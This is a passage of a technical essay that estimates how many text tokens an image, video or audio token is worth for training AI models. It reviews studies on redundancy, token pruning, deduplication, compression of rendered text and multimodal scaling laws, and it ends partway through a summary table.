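Each step quadruples the number of tokens but multiplies the information by only about 3.4. A colour value can carry up to 8 bits, but at 32×32 pixels it carries 3.2, because much of it can be predicted from the values before it. The shortfall is probably larger in full-size photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually show the same bit of wall or sky.

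Video is even more repetitive. For some experiments, Henighan and colleagues used a discrete tokenizer that turns a 64×64-pixel frame into 256 tokens. A photograph came to about 4 nats per token, and a 16-frame clip to about 1. The clip therefore has 16 times as many tokens as the photograph but only about four times as much information.

This comparison is weakened by the photographs and videos coming from different collections and by the clips being very short. The video collection had about 700,000 clips in 100 hours, or half a second each, so successive frames were probably a thirtieth of a second apart. Frames sampled once per second, Google's default, would repeat each other less.

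Even frames that are further apart can add little information. In 2022, Jie Lei, Tamara Berg and Mohit Bansal trained a video model on one random frame per clip. On standard tests of finding clips and answering questions about them, it beat earlier models trained on several frames per clip, although it used several frames during testing. They thought this was partly because the tests rarely depended on the order of events, so they proposed new tests that do.

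### Detail that no question needs

Some detail is hard to predict but useless, such as the exact grain of a wooden lectern. Researchers can test for such detail with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. They remove some of the image tokens and measure how much the model's scores fall.

The simplest way to remove tokens is to shrink the image. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the model Qwen2-VL-7B on eight benchmarks. The table shows the average share of its full score that the model kept, and its scores on MMBench (a general test), OCRBench (text reading) and ChartQA (charts).

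| Image tokens removed | Average score kept | MMBench | OCRBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| 75% | 91% | 75.0 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| 93.75% | 71% | 66.4 | 40.3 | 12.7 |
| 99% | 55% | 51.6 | 13.2 | 12.1 |

Removing three quarters of the tokens did little harm to scores on general questions, but scores on charts and small print fell by about a fifth. The averages also make the reduced images look more useful than they are, because a model can answer some questions correctly without seeing much. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the model still scored 72.8 with 1% of its tokens, while random guessing would score about 50.

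A method that picks which tokens to keep can do better on newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?*, tested Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters on eleven benchmarks. The models kept 94% of their performance on average with 20% of the image tokens, and 97% with about 40%.

Their method chooses tokens to suit the question, so it may keep the clock on the wall for one question and the lecturer's hands for the next. An image in a training set has no single question attached. Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, therefore looked for one set of tokens per image that would serve many questions:

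1. A leading AI model writes about 34 questions and answers for each image.
2. Starting with no image tokens, a program tries adding each token in turn. It scores each by the probability that the tested model then gives to the right answers, using a random fifth of the questions.
3. The program keeps the best token and repeats the step with a fresh sample of questions, until it has 30% of the tokens.
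4. The team tests the chosen tokens on separate benchmark questions.

In a test on 180 images, the best 20% of tokens kept 96% of the full score, and the average over three runs was 93%. After practice questions that overlapped with the test questions were removed, the figure was 91%. The best existing method kept 83%, so poor token selection causes much of the loss in other experiments. *When Text Matters* (2026) supports this with a method that delays its final choice of tokens until halfway through the network. With 90% of the tokens removed from Qwen3-VL-8B, this method kept 91% of performance, while every competing method kept less than 70%.

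By these results, a raw count is 2.5 to 5 times the number of tokens a model needs to answer typical questions. The parts of each picture covered by the other 60 to 80% of tokens may still be useful. Huang's and Cho's methods drop tokens after the vision encoder has processed the whole image, so the remaining tokens may already hold information from their discarded neighbours. All of these experiments also use models that are already trained, and detail that no benchmark tests might still help a model learn during training.

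### Near-duplicate images and clips

The web contains many copies of popular pictures, often with a different crop, size or caption. In 2023, Ryan Webster and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions. They estimated that 700 million of the images, or about 30%, were duplicates.

Other images are different files that show nearly the same thing. Amro Abbas and colleagues addressed these in the same year with a method called SemDeDup. It uses a trained model to turn each image into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters, compares those within each cluster, and keeps one image from each group of near-duplicates. Removing half of the images from part of the LAION data halved the training time with minimal loss of performance.

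Video has the same problem. NVIDIA used a similar method to prepare video for its first Cosmos models and discarded about 30% of the clips.

These results, from only two collections, suggest that duplicates inflate a raw count by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The right threshold for "nearly identical" depends on the use. A thousand photographs of the Eiffel Tower may be nearly useless for learning what the tower looks like but useful for learning how light and weather change a scene. Text has duplicates too, so duplicates distort a conversion factor only if media have more of them, or if a forecaster removes them from the text but not from the media.

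### Overlap with text

A photograph of a dog on grass adds little information about dogs to a model already trained on millions of written descriptions of them. This overlap with text is the least well measured of the four causes, because measuring it requires comparing a picture with everything a model could have learned from text.

Zou, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Caption First, VQA Second*, measured a narrower kind of overlap, between the image captions and the question-and-answer pairs about images that developers often use together to train vision-language models. The team trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each on the same images, with the same token budget. The first had captions and ordinary question-and-answer pairs, and averaged 0.602 on nine image benchmarks. The second had captions of the same images in place of the pairs, and averaged 0.597. The third had question-and-answer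 pairs generated from captions alone, and averaged 0.605.

So the ordinary pairs contained little that the captions didn't. Despite the averages, the MMBench score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 for the model without any pairs. The experiment compares two kinds of text about the same images, so it can't establish how much the images themselves overlap with text. But it shows that counting every annotation of a picture as new data would overstate the total.

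Zou and colleagues also point out that token counts are a poor guide to progress in vision-language models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL was pre-trained on 4.1 trillion tokens and its successor, Qwen3-VL, on about 2.2 trillion. Newer models can still match or beat older ones because the data mix and training methods have changed.

### How many words a small picture is worth

Mutual information measures the overlap between a picture and its caption directly. It is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the caption. Henighan and colleagues estimated it with the formula

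I(X, Y) = E [ log ( p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its caption, p is the probability that the model assigns, and E is the average over real pairs. If captions had nothing to do with their images, p(x, y) would equal p(x) p(y), and the logarithm would be zero. The probability of a pair is also the probability of the image multiplied by the probability of the caption given the image, so the formula reduces to a subtraction:

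I = (caption loss without the image) − (caption loss with the image)

The team measured it as follows:

1. They trained models on image-caption pairs from the web. Each image had 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 tokens, and each caption had up to 128 tokens. Some models predicted captions from images, and others predicted images from captions.
2. They trained each model for another 10,000 steps on an even mixture of complete pairs and pairs with one half left blank. Without this step, a blank image would confuse the model and raise its loss for the wrong reason. The estimates then came out about twice as high.
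3. They measured the loss with and without the other half of the pair, and subtracted.

For models with about a billion parameters, the mutual information was about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits. That is enough to single out one of about 3,000 equally likely options. The best captioning model had a loss of 2.6 nats per text token, or 3.4 nats per word, so a 32×32 image was worth

8 / 3.4 = 2.4 words

which the paper gives as two to three. In tokens, the image was worth 8 / 2.6 = 3.1, about a thousandth of its raw count of 3,072. The same 8 nats are also only about 0.1% of the roughly 6,800 nats that the team estimated for a photograph of this size. The rest is detail that captions don't mention.

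For ordinary pictures, the estimate is best read as a lower bound. The lecture frame has 900 times as many pixels as these 32×32 images. At their resolution, the slide behind the speaker would be too blurred for any model to read a word. The formula also counts only what the caption mentions. If the caption is "Monday's lecture", a model gains nothing by recognising the speaker's gesture or the diagram on the screen. Much of the text in the team's data had little to do with the accompanying picture.

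Larger models extract more information, but Henighan and colleagues found that the mutual information between image and caption grows only with the logarithm of parameter count. Their largest models used about 10% of the information in a caption when predicting the image, and they projected that reaching 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters. At 20%, a thumbnail would be worth about five words.

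The method doesn't strictly guarantee a lower bound, because it subtracts one imperfect loss from another, and errors in the first can push the result up, as happened before the extra training. The paper is also unclear about the source of the 8 nats. It attributes the figure to prediction in both directions, but also reports that models predicting images from captions found much more mutual information than models predicting captions, even though true mutual information is the same in both directions. If the 8 nats came from predicting images, the value in words would be lower still.

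### Text rendered as images

The result is very different when the "caption" includes everything the picture shows. For a scanned page, that is the full text of the page, and researchers have found that a few image tokens can hold a lot of it.

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) trained a model to transcribe pages from very few tokens. In its smallest mode, the model shrinks a page to 512×512 pixels, cuts it into 1,024 patches and merges these into 64 tokens. A second mode uses 640×640 pixels and 100 tokens. The table shows some of their results on 100 English pages. Each ratio is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of image tokens.

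| Text tokens on the page | Ratio, 64 image tokens | Precision | Ratio, 100 image tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
| 900–1,000 | 15.1 | 85.9% | 9.7 | 96.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

The model recovers roughly 97% of the text at ratios of up to about ten text tokens per image token. This is the strongest evidence that an image token can be worth at least as much as a text token. On dense pages, a raw count of image tokens understates the amount of text by a factor of up to ten.

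Other systems that use rendered text achieve lower ratios. In *Glyph*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long documents from images of their pages. With three to four text tokens per image token, the model averaged 50.6 on a set of long-document tasks, against 47.5 for Qwen3-8B, a text model of similar size. The method reduces *Jane Eyre* from about 240,000 text tokens to 80,000 image tokens. For computer code, *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) reports ratios of only 1.7 to 2.0.

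Models without special training manage even less. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (Ge, 2026) tested five vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about the same articles, presented as text and as images. The table shows the results at the settings chosen to protect accuracy. The last column compares how much the models wrote per answer, including their reasoning.

| Model | Text tokens per image token | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from images | Output, images / text |
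|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.36 | 92.7% | 88.2% | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.13 | 91.7% | 87.0% | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.78 | 95.1% | 92.0% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.97 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Glyph | 1.79 | 79.3% | 68.1% | 1.1 |

Glyph lost 11 points compared with its own performance on plain text, a loss that Cheng's comparison with a different model could not show. The Qwen model could transcribe 98.7% of the words in the images, yet it still answered less accurately and wrote twice as much. Recovering text from an image is therefore a weaker test than using it. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) makes a similar point about compression ratios, which count the tokens saved but not the information lost. Whether images or text work better also varies greatly from task to task.

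Some of the recovered text also comes from the decoder's knowledge of language. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR on pages of random letters. In the 64-token mode, precision fell from 88% on normal text to 20%. A traditional system that recognises characters without a language model still reached 90%. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy at high compression comes from guesswork.

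That conclusion is too harsh, because random letters contain far more information than prose. A random mixed-case letter contains 5.7 bits. English is predictable, so a letter of it contains only about one bit, and ordinary text fits into few tokens. Recovering 20% of the random letters therefore gives 1.1 bits per letter, and recovering 88% of the English text gives 0.9. By this rough calculation, the 64 tokens delivered about the same amount of information in both tests.

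Pictures may not be necessary for this kind of compression. In *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) replaced DeepSeek-OCR's vision encoder with simpler ones that compress text tokens directly. One averages the vectors of neighbouring tokens, and it reconstructed text about as well as the vision encoder at moderate compression ratios. A small trained encoder did better at every ratio. For predicting how an article continues, the compressed images helped about as much as keeping only the most recent text. They did help the model recall facts from the earlier text, though less than the best method that compressed the tokens directly.

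Lee's results suggest that the ratios are high because the experiments compare sequence positions with very different capacities. Each of DeepSeek-OCR's continuous image tokens has 1,280 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one token has room for about 20,000 bits, while ten text tokens hold 29 to 53 bits at the rates in the previous section. The experiments establish that an image token can hold the content of several text tokens, and that pages, slides and screenshots can be dense in language, but they don't show the same density for images such as a photograph of a beach.

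Even for slides, which are dense with information, repeated frames can inflate the token count. Suppose the slide in the lecture has 100 words and stays up for the whole minute. Its text takes 125 tokens to write out once, but at Google's default of 70 tokens per frame, the minute's 60 frames take 4,200.

### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a March 2024 post on X that vision supplies far more data than text. His calculation compares a four-year-old child with a large language model:

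child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes  
model: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

The fibres are in the two optic nerves. By this count, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. Training sets have since grown, and Zou and colleagues list 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, which lowers the ratio to about 15.

LeCun accepts that visual data is highly redundant, but he considers this an advantage because self-supervised models learn by predicting one part of the data from another. They could learn nothing from data whose parts had nothing in common, as with the digits of π.

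Experiments partly support him. In 2021, Kaiming He and colleagues hid 75% of the patches in each photograph and trained a model to fill them in, and the model learned features that worked well for recognising objects. BERT, a language model trained in a similar way, had only 15% of its text tokens hidden. Henighan and colleagues also retrained their image predictors to name the object in a picture. Larger predictors made fewer errors, even at sizes where pixel prediction had almost stopped improving. The last few bits a model learns to predict seem to hold much of what matters about a picture's content.

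Some redundancy is useless. A second copy of a photograph is perfectly predictable from the first and adds almost nothing. Redundancy helps when a pattern recurs in new settings, such as the way a cup looks from different sides. SemDeDup's results suggest that large image collections contain plenty of useless redundancy.

LeCun's comparison shows that children receive a very large sensory signal before they can read, so text is not the only large source of data. But his figure for vision counts all the traffic on the optic nerve, including repetition, just as a raw token count would. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the signal contains 50 times as much usable information. LeCun also acknowledges that people can become intelligent without sight.

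### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, reached a very different number by measuring what people do instead of what they see. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2025, they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute. At five characters per word and about one bit per character, that is

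120 × 5 × 1 / 60 = 10 bits per second

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates that people process about 10 bits per second in demanding tasks, including memory contests and solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, 100 million times as much. The lecture's transcript, at 9 to 17 bits per second, is close to the paper's figure for behaviour.

Over the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's example of a child, 10 bits per second adds up to 72 megabytes, about one sixteen-millionth of his estimate. His estimate measures what enters the eye, while the smaller figure measures what a person can act on, so the two are compatible.

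The lower figure, Zheng and Meister's estimate, measures how quickly a person can choose between actions. The brain may learn from much more than it acts on at any moment, so the estimate can't support a conversion from seconds of experience to text tokens. At 2.9 to 5.3 bits per text token, that conversion would give two to three tokens per second, about the same as for speech. A person's limits also need not apply to a model. A student in the lecture follows the speaker or reads the slide, but a model trained on the recording can learn from both at once.

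## Measuring what a non-text token is worth in training

The most direct way to measure what media tokens are worth is to train a model on them and see what improves. Researchers can then express the improvement as the number of text tokens that would have lowered the model's loss by the same amount. Unlike a count of positions or bits, this conversion factor measures training value.

### A conversion factor defined by loss

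The usual starting point is the equation that DeepMind fitted in its work on Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

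To include media, researchers replace D with effective data, the amount of text that would have the same effect as the whole mixture:

D_eff = D_text + τ × D_media

The conversion factor is τ. To measure it, they train a model on the mixture, record its loss L, and solve the equation for the amount of text that would give the same loss:

D_eff = [B / (L − E − A / N^α)]^(1/β)  
τ = (D_eff − D_text) / D_media

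Suppose training on 100 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens gives the same loss as training on 110 billion text tokens alone. Then τ is 10 / 50 = 0.2. If the mixture gives a higher loss than the 100 billion text tokens alone, τ is negative.

The measured worth of a non-text token depends on which loss goes into the equation. Training on a collection of photographs might greatly reduce a model's loss on captions or image tokens without reducing its loss on ordinary text.

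Precision is also a problem, because a small error in the loss produces a large error in the estimated number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) fitted a law to a model with 300 million parameters. The law predicts that increasing the training text from 34 billion tokens by 10% would lower the text loss by only 0.2%. When Khandelwal and colleagues repeated some of their runs with different random seeds, the loss varied by up to 0.3%.

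### The first laws for mixed data

In 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues published an early scaling law for models trained on two media at once. In simplified form, the loss on a balanced mixture of media i and j is

L_ij = (L_i + L_j) / 2 − C_ij + A_ij / N^α + B_ij / D^β

L_i and L_j are the losses the model would have on each medium if trained on that medium alone. C_ij is a constant gain from what the two media have in common, as with a picture and its caption. The last two terms represent competition between the two media, which fades as the model and the dataset grow. Because the law describes the pair as a whole, it can't separate how much images help with text from how much text helps with images.

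Mustafa Shukor and colleagues followed in 2025 with a scaling law for models that take in images but write only text. They found that, for a given amount of computation C, the best model size grows as C^0.53 and the best amount of data as C^0.47. These exponents are close to the even split for text alone, but the law covers only the loss on text tokens.

### Vision tokens that cancel text tokens

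Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a more detailed law to their 268 training runs. Their models have 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. Text, vision and audio each have their own loss and their own version of the equation. For a medium m, effective data is

D_eff = D_unique × φ(r) × exp(Σ v_k h_k)

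D_unique is the number of distinct tokens of medium m, and φ(r) is the value of training on them r times. For every other medium k, h_k is its share of the mixture and v_k is its effect on learning m, which is positive if k helps and negative if it interferes.

The media also compete for space in the network, so the law replaces N with an effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N × exp(c × (1 − h_m))

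The table gives the fitted coefficients. R* is a constant in φ(r).

| Coefficient | Text | Vision | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, remaining loss in nats per token | 1.91 | 5.67 | 4.36 |
| α, effect of model size | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| β, effect of data | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| v, effect of text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| v, effect of vision | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| v, effect of audio | 0.15 | 0.13 | – |
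| R*, limit on the value of repetition | – | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| c, sharing of parameters | −0.46 | −0.85 | −1.87 |

The value of α for vision is uncertain, since the paper's appendix gives 0.57.

Vision and text interfere with each other. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens, vision has a share of 1/11, so the effective amount of text is

10¹² × exp(−0.558 / 11) ≈ 950 billion tokens

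The 100 billion vision tokens cancel the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens, so τ is about −0.5. Competition for parameters further worsens text prediction, as if the model were about 4% smaller.

Measured in bits, a vision token holds about three times as much information as a text token, since the remaining loss per token is 5.67 for vision and 1.91 for text. But training on vision tokens makes the model worse at predicting text.

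The figure of −0.5 is weakly supported, though. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed all the v terms and fitted the law again, its average error barely changed, and its worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. The estimate for vision's effect on text also ranges from −0.04 to −0.58 depending on which model sizes they include. They report that text loss stayed flat when they held text at 100 billion tokens and varied the split between vision and audio. The experiments are better evidence that vision data doesn't help with text than that it does harm.

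Audio had no reliable effect on text, since its coefficient of 0.15 is smaller than the variation between fits. Sharing a model reduces performance most for audio. If audio makes up 10% of the training tokens, the model predicts audio as if it had only 19% of its parameters, compared with 47% for vision and 66% for text at the same share.

The effect of text on vision depends on the task. Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the coefficient separately for writing captions and for generating pictures. Text helped with captions (+0.40) but interfered with generating pictures (−0.72), a difference that the overall coefficient of −0.58 does not show.

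### Repeating images and audio

A developer who runs short of pictures or recordings can go through the same ones again. In the law, r passes over a dataset are worth as much as

φ(r) = 1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(r − 1) / R*))

passes over fresh data. However large r becomes, φ(r) can't exceed 1 + R*, which is 2.0 for vision and 2.76 for audio. The table shows the value of each pass, as a share of a pass over fresh data.

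| Pass | Vision | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 63% | 76% |
| Third | 23% | 43% |
| Fifth | 3% | 14% |

Five passes over 5 billion vision tokens are therefore worth 9.9 billion fresh tokens, although the model processes 25 billion. In the experiments, larger models trained this way had a higher vision loss than models trained for one pass over 15 billion fresh tokens. With audio, five passes over 5 billion tokens did about as well as one pass over 10 billion. The smallest models lost little from repetition, probably because they were too small to make full use of fresh data either.

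Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that repeating vision or audio data beyond two passes has negligible benefits, but this is too strong for audio, where the third pass is still worth 43% of a fresh one. Their example of applying the law also goes beyond two passes. For a planned model with 120 billion parameters, a budget of 15 trillion tokens, and equal importance for all three media, the recommended mixture repeats 1 trillion vision tokens 2.6 times and 500 billion audio tokens 5.3 times, and leaves more than 5 trillion of the available text tokens unused. When one medium is scarce and the developer cares about it, repeating its data can be the best use of computation even if each repeat adds little.

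Text seems to tolerate repetition better. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text. But they didn't use mixture-of-experts models, which later work suggests overfit sooner, even on text. The difference between media may therefore be partly due to the type of model used.

### Exchange rates for captions and web pages

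Liew and colleagues measured exchange rates between kinds of data more directly. They trained models on educational web text and then switched them to data with images, either all at once or mixed with more text. One kind of image data consisted of pictures with captions. The other consisted of interleaved documents, which are web pages with the images left in place among the text. Their law is

L = L₀ + A / D_base^α ± shift

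For the loss on text, D_base = D_text + w × D_media, where w is the exchange rate. The shift is a separate change, caused by the model adapting to a new kind of data. The team counted whole training batches, so a "caption token" can be part of a picture or its caption.

| Loss measured | Token to convert | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | one token of interleaved documents | 0.77 text tokens |
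| Text | one caption token | 0.44 text tokens |
| Interleaved documents | one text token | 1.34 interleaved tokens |
| Captions | one text token | 0.013 caption tokens |

A caption token is worth about 77 text tokens (1 / 0.013) when measured by the loss on captions, but 0.44 text tokens when measured by the loss on text. The two conversion factors for the same data differ by a factor of about 175.

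The rates for text loss also look better than they are, because they leave out the shift. As training continues, the shift in text loss approaches

B₀ × kR / (kR + 1 − R)

where R is the share of image data in the mixture. For captions, B₀ is 0.741 and k is 0.105, so at a share of 45% the text loss rises by almost 0.06 nats. More training doesn't remove this penalty, and in the experiments it was about the same for larger models.

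In one run, a model with 300 million parameters trained on 34 billion text tokens, mixed from the start with 27 billion caption tokens (45% of the data), and reached a text loss of 3.410. By the fitted law, the same text alone would have given a loss of 3.376, and only 23 billion text tokens would have been needed to reach 3.410. The net effect of the captions was therefore equivalent to removing about 10 billion text tokens, which makes τ roughly −0.4, not 0.44.

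Under this law, adding an equal amount of caption data lowers the text loss only if the model has fewer than about 8 billion text tokens. Above that, extra data helps so little that the harm from the shift outweighs the gain.

Interleaved documents do better. Adding 34 billion tokens of them to 34 billion text tokens would have the same effect as adding about 6 billion more text tokens, which makes τ about 0.2. But the documents also contain ordinary prose, which Liew and colleagues filtered to match the quality of the text data. That prose could account for the entire gain, so the pictures aren't necessarily worth 0.2 text tokens per position.

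The order of the training data also matters. With the same text and captions, a model trained on all the text first and then on captions alone ended with a text loss of 6.31 instead of 3.41, having largely lost its ability to predict ordinary text. It predicted captions better but was no better overall at answering questions about images. A conversion factor measured with one training schedule may therefore not apply to another.

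### Adding video to a full text budget

In both studies, the image data came with captions, so its effect on text loss could have come from the pictures or from the captions' wording. Tong and colleagues separated these effects by adding video without text. They compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data.

The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and falls as prediction improves. The model with video did slightly better than the text-only model on held-out text from the same source as the training data, but slightly worse on a separate collection of notes. The model with captioned images in place of video had the worst perplexity on both.

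Half a trillion video tokens therefore had almost no effect on text prediction, which puts τ near zero. Tong and colleagues attribute the harm from captioned images to the captions, whose language differs from that of ordinary web text. They measured this difference as the distance between vectors representing each text's meaning. The distance was 0.196 for web captions and 0.286 for model-written captions, which also harmed text prediction more.

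This explanation fits the penalty that Liew and colleagues found for captions, and the smaller one for interleaved documents, whose prose resembles the text data. It fits less well with Khandelwal and colleagues' result, since they attribute the interference to vision data in general. But their vision data consisted entirely of image-caption pairs, so caption wording may partly explain the interference. Their models also used the same experts for all media, whereas the main model in Tong and colleagues' comparison had separate layers for text and images.

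In other experiments, whether multimodal training helped or hurt text prediction depended on the type of model. With 10²¹ FLOP of training, an ordinary model trained on both media reached a text perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. With mixtures of experts, the multimodal model was slightly worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0. Both differences amount to only about 0.02 nats per token.

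### Replacing pictures with blanks

The cleanest test of what pictures contribute comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they could see the images:

1. Both models trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data, in the same order and with the same settings.
2. The first model received the image patches as usual. For the second, the team replaced each patch with the same blank token, so that the sequence kept its length but contained no picture.
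3. Both models learned only by predicting text, including the text that accompanied the images.
4. The team repeated the comparison at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters.

The loss on ordinary text hardly changed. Across the budgets tested, the blank version's loss ranged from 0.095% lower to 0.128% higher, averaging 0.006% lower. The best balance between model size and data was also nearly the same.

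For a small model like the one with 300 million parameters, a 0.1% change in loss corresponds to about 4% more text. If Wu and colleagues' models were equally sensitive, a τ of about 0.1, positive or negative, could go undetected in a single comparison. The average is much closer to zero, so any consistent benefit is probably small.

Pictures helped the models predict the accompanying text, and the benefit grew with the computation spent on image-text data. As that computation rose from about 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the disadvantage of the blank version rose from 3.4% to 8.1% of the loss, an increase that a fixed conversion factor would not capture.

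The models also took fifteen text-only tests of spatial reasoning, such as following a route from written directions. At the largest size, the model trained on pictures scored 44.3%, compared with 39.9% for the one trained with blanks. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, the scores were 27.6% and 21.0%. Average scores on fifteen general language tests were about the same.

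Training on images can help a model with text problems in ways that average text loss doesn't show. But the gain was uneven, at only about 1.2 points for two of the middle model sizes and absent for another, and the team trained only one pair of models per size.

### How quickly the need for vision data grows

A developer who wants a model to generate or understand images must also know how many images to train it on. Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes with fixed amounts of computation, C, to find the best balance between parameters and data. The optimal number of training tokens grew as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for vision.

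Tong and colleagues calculate that, because the exponents differ, the ratio of vision data to text data should grow with model size N as N^0.57. A model of 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much vision data per text token as a model of 1 billion, and a model of 1 trillion would need 51 times as much. With mixtures of experts, the exponents were closer, at 0.64 for vision and 0.59 for text, so by the same calculation the ratio would grow only about tenfold between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

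Khandelwal and colleagues found no such difference. In their experiments, the best amount of data grew as C^0.50 for both text and vision. The two teams measured different things under the name of vision loss:

| | Khandelwal and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | discrete, from a codebook of 131,072 entries | continuous vectors |
| Task | predict the next token | remove noise from the image |
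| Loss | cross-entropy, including the caption text | squared error, images only |
| Data exponent for vision | 0.50 | 0.63 to 0.64 |

Discrete tokens from the Emu3.5 tokenizer preserve a picture's visual detail, much of which is unpredictable however much data the model has. The continuous vectors in Tong and colleagues' experiments come from SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, discards much of the fine detail. We have no reason to expect the two losses to fall at the same rate, so neither exponent applies to images in general.

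The exponents also depend on the estimation method. Wu and colleagues applied two standard methods to the same training runs and got exponents of 0.65 and 0.58 for the best model size. That gap of 0.07 is not much smaller than the 0.10 gap between vision and text in Tong and colleagues' results.

The exponents describe how much vision data a model needs to become good at vision. They don't measure how many text tokens that data could replace.

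### What text teaches about images

Transfer from text to images is easier to find than transfer in the other direction. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of vision data, the models generated better pictures. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training an image-captioning model from scratch with starting from an already trained language model. The one trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much image-text data to reach a similar loss.

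This can be reconciled with the finding that a text token is worth only 0.013 caption tokens, because even a low exchange rate can add up to a large benefit when text is as plentiful as it is now. At that rate, a language model trained on 2 trillion tokens of text would start with the equivalent of 26 billion caption tokens. Liew and colleagues gave their models only tens of billions of text tokens, worth less than 1 billion caption tokens.

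Different kinds of media data can also substitute for each other. In one of Tong and colleagues' experiments, one model was trained on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. Other models were trained on only 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text, and all answered visual questions better. The result was similar for models that predicted what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of robot data improved predictions more than doubling the robot data did.

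### Richer captions at the same token count

The value of image data also depends on what the accompanying text contains. Zou and colleagues found that questions about images add little to captions, and tried to put more knowledge into the captions themselves. They paired related images, such as two breeds of dog, and had a language model describe what the two had in common and how they differed. They then trained models on about 50 billion tokens with either the original captions or the paired ones.

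A language model counted the separate facts in each training sample, such as objects, properties and relationships. The count rose from 22 to 32, and average scores rose too:

| Benchmarks | Original captions | Paired captions |
|---|---|---|
| General tests with images | 0.593 | 0.602 |
| Practical tests with images | 0.397 | 0.440 |
| General tests with text only | 0.496 | 0.528 |

Because the token budget was held constant, these gains must come from what the tokens contain. Zou and colleagues conclude that knowledge density drives progress more than task format does.

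The evidence that density caused the gains is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. A paired sample has two images, so 32 facts per sample is only 16 per image, fewer than before. The comparison between images may explain the gains instead. Most of the improvement on text comes from one 198-question test, GPQA-Diamond, where the gain of 7 points is about 14 more correct answers. Long descriptions of three or more related images, which the team also expected to be rich in knowledge, lowered the average score on general image tests to 0.572.

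### Learning language from speech alone

Speech is a candidate for replacing text in training because it consists of language, but models learn language from it less efficiently. In 2024, Santiago Cuervo and Ricard Marxer studied models trained on speech recordings without any text. The models' grasp of grammar and meaning improved predictably with more computation, but up to a thousand times more slowly than that of text models.

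This is probably because most audio tokens record how the voice sounds, so the model has to extract the words before it can learn from them.

Newer results on audio concern a different question, the best balance between model size and data. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best amount of audio data grows with computation C only as C^0.38, so extra computation is better used on a larger model. SODA, an earlier study of audio models, found C^0.58, which favours more data. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they used mixtures of experts and carefully filtered recordings. Both figures are based on how well a model predicts audio, so they don't overturn Cuervo and Marxer's result on language skills.

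### Can media replace missing text?

The table puts the estimates of τ on a common scale. Each estimate is the number of text tokens that one added token is worth, measured by the loss on ordinary text.

| Experiment | Added data | Text tokens per added token |
|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | images with captions, discrete tokens | about −0.5 |
| Liew and colleagues | images with captions, continuous tokens | about −0.4 |
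| Khandelwal and colleagues | audio, half of it with text | about 0 |
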